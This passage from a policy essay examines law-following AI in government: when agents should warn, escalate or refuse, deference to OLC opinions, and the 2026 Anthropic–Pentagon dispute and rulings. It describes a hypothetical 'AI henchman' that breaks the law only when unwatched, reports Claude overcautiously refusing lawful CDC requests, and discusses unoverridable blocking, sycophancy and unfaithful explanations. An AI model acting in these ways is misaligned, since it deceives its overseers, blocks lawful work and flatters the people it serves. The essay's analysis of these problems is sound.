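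They worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman", which is a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so would help its principal and it expects to get away with it. A henchman might refuse to falsify a figure that an auditor will check, because a scandal would hurt its principal, but falsify one that nobody will check. An agency that tested it only under close supervision could easily mistake it for a law-following AI.

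Some scholars would rather hold people liable for what their AI agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues consider liability a useful addition but think it works badly in government, where officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. They would require anyone who wants to use an agent in such a setting to show beforehand that the agent follows the law.

They think the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law matter much more than niche rules, and they don't insist that an agent obey every law perfectly. They are unsure about the full list. On this view, an agent should certainly refuse to hack a political rival's email, but a doubtful travel claim might deserve only a warning. A short list could, however, leave out the laws that presidents and their lawyers have actually fought over, such as the War Powers Resolution, the Impoundment Control Act and the Presidential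 Records Act.

### How sure should the system be?

O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting an agent take some legal risk, which means it could sometimes do things it judges may be illegal. Officials take legal risks all the time, so an agent that refused whenever it had doubts about legality would be almost useless to them.

Even a fairly accurate agent could refuse too often. Suppose an agency gives it 10,000 instructions a month, of which 20 are illegal. The agent recognises all 20 but also wrongly judges 1% of the lawful instructions to be illegal. It then refuses about 100 lawful instructions along with the 20 illegal ones, so five out of six refusals are mistakes. Those mistakes would waste a few minutes if the agent only warned the user, but they would block about 100 lawful decisions every month if it refused to act and nobody could overrule it.

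It makes sense to require more certainty for stronger objections. A modest doubt can justify a warning, and a serious doubt can justify asking a superior. An AI system should probably refuse outright only when an order is nearly as obviously illegal as one a soldier must disobey.

### Does an OLC opinion settle the matter?

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, whereas earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into fixed code. They expect future agents to find the relevant laws, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Inside the executive branch, though, those lawyers work for the president and have to follow OLC.

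An agent that always accepted OLC's view would have helped the CIA plan waterboarding in August 2002. Law-following AI of this kind would stop officials only until OLC approved their plans. If the agent never accepted OLC's view, it would be putting its own reading of the law, learned in a private company's training, above the attorney general's, and it would block lawful policies whenever it misread a statute.

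As a compromise, the agent could follow OLC on arguable questions but refuse plainly illegal orders. It could also ask to see OLC's opinion instead of taking an official's word for it. In a campaign like the boat strikes, where the opinion is secret, an agent preparing a target file could at least record that it had not seen the legal basis for the strike. A court order should outrank OLC's opinion. After Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to comply with the Presidential Records Act, an agent should have refused to delete their official messages, whatever OLC had said about the act.

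The compromise of refusing only plainly illegal orders might not have stopped the waterboarding. Even Daniel Levin, who rewrote OLC's torture memo, thought the legality of waterboarding was a close question. An agent following this rule might have agreed with him and deferred to OLC. The May 2026 agenda treats the effect of OLC's opinions on government AI as an open question, which seems right.

### Other objections to law-following AI

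One complaint is that it makes no sense to impose legal duties on software, since many of them depend on what someone knows or intends. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that AI agents can understand laws, reason about them and try to comply, so the law can require them to do so without making them legal persons or giving them rights. For government systems this dispute may not matter much, because Congress could impose the duty on the agency that buys the system.

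The technical difficulty is more serious. Rozenshtein lists law-following AI as a possible remedy but says nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what "following the law" means. He also notes that a president could veto a statute restricting his own AI systems, and that the government could use secrecy to exempt some of them from checks.

The 2026 agenda also raises a military objection, the question of whether an enemy could exploit legal limits that commanders can't easily override. An enemy who knew that a weapon would never fire near a hospital could put rocket launchers beside one. But an enemy can exploit law-abiding human soldiers in the same way, so this is mainly a reason to get the rule right, since the laws of war don't forbid every attack near a hospital.

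Finally, officials may ask why a technology company's values should limit an elected government. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an AI system that follows the law is more legitimate than one that follows its developer's values, because democratic legislatures made the law. This is convincing when a statute is clear, but someone has to choose between readings of an unclear one, and the developer may end up doing so through how it trains the model.

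### What developers tell their models

Developers already make some of these choices. By 2025, leading AI companies were instructing their agents to follow the law, according to O'Keefe and colleagues.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic observes that people trying to seize power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse such cooperation, as some of those people might have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude may raise concerns, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline. For now, Anthropic tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. But Claude may report a problem through a channel that someone with the authority has approved.

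In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI also told its models in 2025 not to take illegal actions. It warned them against taking it upon themselves to enforce the law, for instance by whistleblowing. Both companies therefore want a model to decline illegal tasks without leaking information.

These documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic also says its constitution covers its general-purpose models and not necessarily its specialised ones, so an official can't assume that a version built for the government follows all the same rules.

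### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over what the military could do with Claude became one over who controls government AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The department's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

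In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

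Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the armed forces' future. People make the same counter-majoritarian objection to judges, in almost the same words.

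The argument against letting a supplier control military use of its technology has some force. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, an officer in an emergency might have needed a private company's permission. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology.

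But a supplier who won't sell on the buyer's terms doesn't usually have a veto over the buyer. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions.

### Contract terms and refusals

Anthropic's two restrictions were promises its customer had made rather than refusals by Claude. Lin called them "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change the model or switch it off once the department was running it. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the contract would not have stopped Claude from answering, and Anthropic could have objected only if it found out.

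A refusal by the model, by contrast, happens immediately and can happen even when the contract allows the task. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that the agency had asked for anything illegal, so the refusals look more like overcaution than useful objections.

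The restrictions also went further than law-following AI would. Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses that might be legal, because it thought the law had not caught up with AI. A law-following AI would accept the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" and object only to the unlawful ones. The two sides could still disagree about what was lawful, and inside the executive branch OLC would normally settle the question.

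### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the administration appealed. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

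Lin gave her final decision on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair chance to respond, and misused a statute about sabotage by an adversary. The government's behaviour made its fears hard to believe. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security, and the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the department free to buy AI from another company.

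The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the majority thought did not require a bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

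The majority relied partly on the model's refusals. According to Steptoe, the majority cited Claude's failure to answer researchers at one agency and found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions.

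The court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The California record contains a milder account of what may be the same episode. In that account, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic's two restrictions. A model that refuses illegal orders might not do what a commander wants, and the developer's good motives would not protect the company from exclusion. The Pentagon might find it harder to defend an exclusion if the refused order was plainly illegal, but the official who gave that order may well be the one who decides whether to exclude the company.

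On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and Rozenshtein has also filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether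 to rehear the case. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

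## Is an AI objection more like internal legal review or judicial review?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over the military. Courts have something close to a veto over unlawful government action, while most government lawyers can only try to persuade. Designers can give an AI system either kind of power. Its objection works much like internal legal review if a superior can override it, and is closer to a court ruling, though without a hearing or an appeal, if nobody inside the executive can.

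Very little published work directly compares AI objections with internal legal review and judicial review. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest when they ask whether a law requiring the executive branch to use law-following AI would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law. They leave the question open, so most of the comparison below is inference from how the human institutions work.

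| Feature | Internal legal review | Judicial review | AI objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The president, through the attorney general; statutes for some offices | The Constitution and statutes | The agency that installs the system, or Congress; a developer shapes its standards |
| Timing | Usually before the act | Usually after someone sues | Before or during the act |
| Who can override | A superior, and ultimately the president | A higher court | Whoever the designers choose, or nobody |
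| Reasons given | Written in formal opinions, often oral otherwise | Usually written, after hearing both sides | Available on request, but perhaps not the real cause of the answer |
| Precedent | OLC usually follows its own | Lower courts must follow higher ones | Only what the designers supply; a new version may answer differently |
| Publicity | Often secret | Mostly public | Secret unless someone releases the records |
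| Removal | The president can dismiss the senior lawyers | Congress must impeach and convict a judge | The agency can replace or reconfigure the system |
| Cost to the objector | Possible loss of a job or career | Small, because judges have secure posts | None to the system; the developer may lose business |

### Where AI resembles a government lawyer

An AI assistant, like an agency lawyer, can object while officials are still drafting a plan. It doesn't need a plaintiff, so it can object to an unlawful transfer between two government accounts even if nobody could sue over it.

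An AI system might also notice things that OLC would miss, because OLC relies on the facts officials give it. In its opinion on capturing Nicolás Maduro, OLC wrote that it had been "told to assume" that as many as 200 armed guards protected him. It had also been "assured" that there was no contingency plan to occupy Venezuela, according to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). An AI system that helped plan the operation could have checked those statements against the planning files, if officials had given it the files.

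The Pentagon's chatbot may already have produced an objection. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, apparently a custom interface to Google's Gemini model that could handle some sensitive but unclassified data, according to 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*. A user reportedly described a hypothetical attack resembling the second strike on 2 September, and the chatbot's response called the order to kill the survivors "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey", according to Wilkins's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel*.

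The evidence for this is thin. Patrice's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* (2025) traces the story to a Reddit post that another news site had reported, and the chatbot's answer would have depended on how the user described the two men. Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025) reports that the White House insisted the real strikes were lawful. The Army lawyer who advised on the second strike reportedly thought so too. Even if the exchange was genuine, the chatbot's answer was only advice, and a service member could have taken it to a judge advocate or ignored it.

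The system's legal authority could come from the president, as OLC's does, if his agencies installed it on his instructions. Congress could instead require the system by statute, as it did with inspectors general, and then the president could not lawfully simply switch off the objections. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a statute that made software refuse to follow the president's reading of the law would probably face a serious constitutional challenge. It would be easier to defend if it let him override the software in writing.

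### Standards from a private company

Unlike the head of OLC, whom the Senate confirms, the people who train a commercial model need no outside confirmation, even though their decisions affect how it reads a statute. One such decision is whether the model should follow a law's literal text or its purpose, a question O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) raise in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Judges argue about this in public, but a developer might settle it unknowingly or without telling its customers.

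An agency could try to take this choice back by telling the system how to decide legal questions. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two options in their article on law-following AI. The system could rely on its own legal reasoning, but it might then reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. Or it could predict how a court would rule, as federal judges do when they apply state law that the state's courts haven't settled. O'Keefe and colleagues would exclude bribes, hidden evidence and a likely presidential pardon from the prediction, since none of these makes an action legal.

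Many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, so predicting how a court would rule on them is not much use. On those questions, an agency would probably tell its AI systems to follow OLC. That would reduce the developer's influence, but less than it might seem, because OLC has never addressed most of the small legal questions that come up in an ordinary office.

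The developer can also change the system's answers by accident. When OLC abandons a published position, it can issue an opinion that explains why, but a new version of a model might interpret hundreds of regulations differently without anyone having decided that it should. An agency could limit this by giving the old and new versions the same legal questions and having its lawyers examine every answer that changed.

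The system can at least give reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues describe software that maps how each step of a legal argument supports the conclusion, which would help a lawyer find weak steps. A model's explanation might still not reflect how it reached its answer. The workshop participants noted a similar problem in courts, where judges often omit some of the reasoning behind a result from their opinions.

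### An objector that can't resign

A judge advocate who objects may lose a promotion or a job. An AI system has no career, so a defense secretary can't deter it from objecting by firing other objectors. This is an advantage, especially after Hegseth dismissed some of the military's top lawyers.

But an objection also puts less pressure on a president when the objector risks nothing by making it. George W. Bush retreated in 2004 when he learned that his FBI director and other senior officials might resign. If the only objector had been a computer at the NSA, the White House could have had someone reconfigure it, and there would have been no resignations to prompt questions from the public.

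According to Lawfare, the AI system also risks nothing by approving an illegal plan, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Lawyers can face professional discipline. The bar complaint against T. Elliot Gaiser over his approval of the boat strikes may fail, but it still gives other government lawyers a personal reason to be careful.

When an AI system objects to an order, its developer suffers many of the consequences. The appeals court that let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic cited Claude's refusals as a reason to fear that Claude might fail during an operation. Another company could reasonably respond by training its next model to refuse less. If so, the government could make AI systems more compliant by choosing which ones to buy, much as it can make lawyers more compliant by dismissing a few of them.

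### One model at thousands of desks

Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon made its Gemini tool available to all military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. No government lawyer advises that many people directly, and a flaw in the model's legal reasoning could affect all of them.

Suppose an illegal order passes through five offices, and the reviewer in each has an 80% chance of noticing the problem. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000. If they all rely on one model that has the same 80% chance and gives everyone the same answer, all five will miss it in one case in five. Real lawyers are less independent than this example assumes, since they have similar training and must follow OLC. Even so, Patrick Philbin found the gaps in John Yoo's surveillance opinions partly because he was a different person with a different specialism.

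Wrong refusals spread in the same way. When a lawyer wrongly refuses a task, a colleague can usually take over. But if every colleague depends on the same model and nobody can do the work without it, a wrong refusal by the model stops the work. This could happen even if the designers meant only to let the model decline to take part.

OLC has a similar reach, because one opinion binds every agency that answers to the president. But OLC answers relatively few questions, and people then apply its answers with some common sense, whereas a model might apply a rule to every file. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to automated monitoring of compliance with European privacy law, which could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended.

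Anyone who could change the model's reading of the law would also have great power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following system at once. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these systems to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. The same worry applies to OLC and to whoever prepares a software update.

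Using several systems would help if they were different enough. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) imagines an AI adviser for the president made up of separate agents, perhaps including one for legal analysis and one for challenging plans. DiNapoli, an Army judge advocate writing in a personal capacity, suggests keeping the agents' data apart so that a fact invented by one doesn't reach the others. That would stop some factual errors from spreading, but it wouldn't do much about a misreading of the law if all the agents ran on the same underlying model.

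### One strike under four designs

Suppose a combatant command plans to bomb a fuel depot at 2 a.m. on Friday. A smuggling gang owns the depot, and six workers sleep there. The command's planning system flags the strike as unlawful because the United States is not in an armed conflict with the gang, and because the workers' deaths would be excessive even if it were.

If the system's role is to advise, it finishes the target file and attaches its reasons for objecting. These might resemble a mock legal review that Just Security published after the boat strikes began, which set out what a staff judge advocate should have told the commander before the first strike. The commander reads the objection, probably asks his own lawyer, and decides. He is accountable for the strike, along with anyone else who knowingly helps carry out a plainly illegal order. A mistaken objection delays the command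 by only a few minutes.

If the system declines its part, officers have to choose the weapon, estimate the casualties and write the file themselves, and they and the commander are accountable for what they do. A mistaken refusal could cause a delay of several hours. It could also lead to deaths, because tired people working by hand may make errors that the software would have avoided. If the command no longer has anyone who can do the work, the strike doesn't happen.

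**The system waits for a written override.** The rules allow the head of the combatant command, or his deputy if he is unavailable, to override it. He has to answer both objections. He might write that the gang has been attacking American troops and that a smaller bomb would spare the building where the workers sleep. The system then finishes the file, and an investigator can later see who decided and why. If the system was wrong, its objection still delays the strike until he can be reached, which could mean missing the target.

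**The system blocks the strike without appeal.** Neither the commander nor the president can overrule it. The six workers live if the system was right, but if it was wrong, the gang keeps its fuel and people may die as a result. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon that refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger allies who are relying on it. It would be unfair to blame the commander, who had no power to order the strike. Responsibility lies mostly with whoever decided, perhaps years earlier, to install a system that nobody could overrule. The commander can't argue his case before the system as he could before a judge, so he would probably look for other software.

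Now suppose that on Thursday afternoon OLC approves the strike. It advises that the United States is in an armed conflict with the gang, and that the depot is a lawful target because its profits pay for the gang's attacks. This resembles OLC's reported theory about drug boats, that the drugs are military targets because they earn money for the cartels (The Intercept, 2025, citing two sources).

OLC's opinion settles for the executive branch whether there is an armed conflict, but not necessarily whether killing six workers would be excessive. According to AP, OLC wrote in the Maduro opinion that the president's power to authorise an operation did not make "any and all use of force" in carrying it out lawful. A planning system that had to follow OLC would therefore still have to judge whether killing the workers would be excessive.

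The advisory system would note that OLC had rejected its objection about the armed conflict but repeat its warning about the workers, and the commander would still decide. Its position would be roughly that of the Pentagon lawyers who, according to CNN, raised concerns about the boat strikes but could not overrule OLC.

The system that declines its part would resume work once someone had changed the plan to protect the workers. Until then, the officers would have to carry on without it. If its designers had told it to follow its own reading of the law over OLC's, it would keep refusing even if the plan were changed to protect the workers.

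Under the written-override design, the official could cite OLC on the armed conflict but would still have to answer the objection about the workers. He might be tempted to cite OLC for both. The system could send back a form that didn't mention the workers, but it should not keep rejecting his answers because it finds them unpersuasive, since that would turn his override into a request for permission.

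The choice is harder for the blocking system. If it ignores OLC, it has more power over the law than any lawyer in the Defense Department. If it defers to OLC, its decision is no longer final, and in practice the command needs OLC's approval for the strike. Requiring that approval might be sensible for starting a new military campaign, but it would be far too slow for individual targets.

OLC's approval would also affect accountability in practice. Its opinion on the boat strikes reportedly protects the troops involved from prosecution, but that protection may be incomplete. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer 2026) considers how a future administration could decide whom to prosecute anyway. In the depot example, the commander would have a weaker defense if OLC had never considered the workers and the system's warning about them was still in the file.

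Officials can also be held politically accountable for actions that government lawyers approved. The proposed articles of impeachment against Hegseth cover the Iran war, the boat strikes and the capture of Maduro, and Talking Points Memo points out that OLC had written at least one memo supporting each operation.

### Does an override answer the democratic objection?

If the president can override an AI system, unelected machines do not have the last word. This answers the counter-majoritarian objection at least as well for a system that only advises as it does for government lawyers, because a president who dislikes the system's legal views doesn't have to find a new head of OLC and persuade the Senate to confirm them.

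But officials who can override an AI's objection might not do so. DiNapoli cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would, based on AI insights, override a decision they had already planned, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. The respondents were business executives, so the survey is weak evidence about government. Still, if junior officials treat every warning as an order, a lawful policy could fail in thousands of offices without the president learning why. A private company would also have helped decide which policies drew warnings.

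The best reply is that AI objections could be much easier to find and correct than human ones. A president could ask for every objection the systems had raised in the past month, grouped by statute, and then reverse a mistaken reading in all the affected offices with one order. Presidents have never been able to get such a list from their lawyers. This reply seems good as long as the agencies keep records, someone reads them, and staff can still do the work if a system declines. It fails if a system can block an order without appeal, because the president would know about the mistake but be unable to correct it.

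### Would a system bound by OLC have accepted the torture memos?

It would have accepted them for the techniques that OLC approved. It might even have made the CIA's programme run more smoothly, because a human interrogator with doubts could have asked to leave.

A defender of such a system could reply that a system that followed OLC could still have objected when interrogators exceeded the limits of OLC's advice. The CIA's interrogators went beyond what Bybee had approved, and the agency's inspector general did not report this until May 2004. A system that received the interrogation logs could have compared each session with the approved method and objected to the first one that exceeded it.

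That would have been valuable, but it would not have ended the programme, because the CIA could have gone back to OLC for further approvals, as it did in 2004. A later OLC could also leave an AI system less to check. Just Security says that the Venezuela opinion relied heavily on the president's determinations of fact as well as law. If a system had to accept his factual determinations too, it could hardly object that they were wrong.

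An exception for plainly illegal orders would have helped in 2002 only if the designers had put waterboarding on the list of plainly illegal acts before OLC approved it, and the administration had not then changed the list.

### Could AI approval become an excuse?

An official accused of breaking the law might say that he had checked with the government's AI system and it had raised no objection. OLC opinions already help officials in this way. Ghiotto (2025) discusses them as part of the "gloss of lawfulness" that can surround an illegal order. An AI system could give a similar gloss to decisions too small or too hurried for OLC to review.

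A chatbot's approval should give an official much less legal protection than OLC's. The rule against punishing people who relied on official advice applies only if the adviser had authority to give it. A chatbot has no such authority, though the Justice Department could try to give it some by telling agencies to treat its answers as OLC's. An official might also use the chatbot's answer as evidence of good faith. Bybee's memo suggested that interrogators could show good faith by consulting experts, and a lawyer could easily make the same argument about consulting a chatbot.

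An AI's approval would also be easier to get than a lawyer's. Barack Obama had to find respected lawyers to support his reading of the War Powers Resolution, and they had reputations to protect. An official with a chatbot can keep rewording the question until he gets the answer he wants. DiNapoli worries that sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree with their users, could create a "dangerous echo chamber" around a president.

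If officials let the system make the decision as well, there may be nobody left for the victim to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but not an AI agent, because the statute covers only a "person". In their example, the state is immune from suit, and the medical staff are not liable because the forged note deceived them.

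The best reply to the worry that officials will use AI approval as an excuse is that a good record can weaken that excuse. If the system saves every version of a question, an investigator can see that an official asked five times and left the sleeping workers out of the fifth version. Such records are hard to get from the present system. Judge Engelmayer had to give the government a fourteen-day deadline to tell him who had read the boat-strike opinion, according to Diario Libre's *Un juez de EE. UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026). Someone other than the official would have to control the record, or the official could delete the four earlier versions that count against him.

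Agencies could also require a named person to approve each serious decision, and could state that the system's approval gives that person no legal protection. O'Keefe and colleagues ask in their 2026 research agenda when such requirements actually make individuals accountable. The requirements probably don't if one officer has to approve 300 targets in a shift, because he can't examine them all and will mostly sign what the system gives him.

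A president who blamed an AI system for his order might create a legal problem for himself. DiNapoli notes that OLC has long recognised that a president can't delegate some decisions, such as whether to approve a bill, and asks whether the Constitution also requires him to exercise independent judgement when he uses AI. If it does, a president who defended a military order by saying he had simply followed the model's recommendation would give his critics another argument that the order was unlawful.
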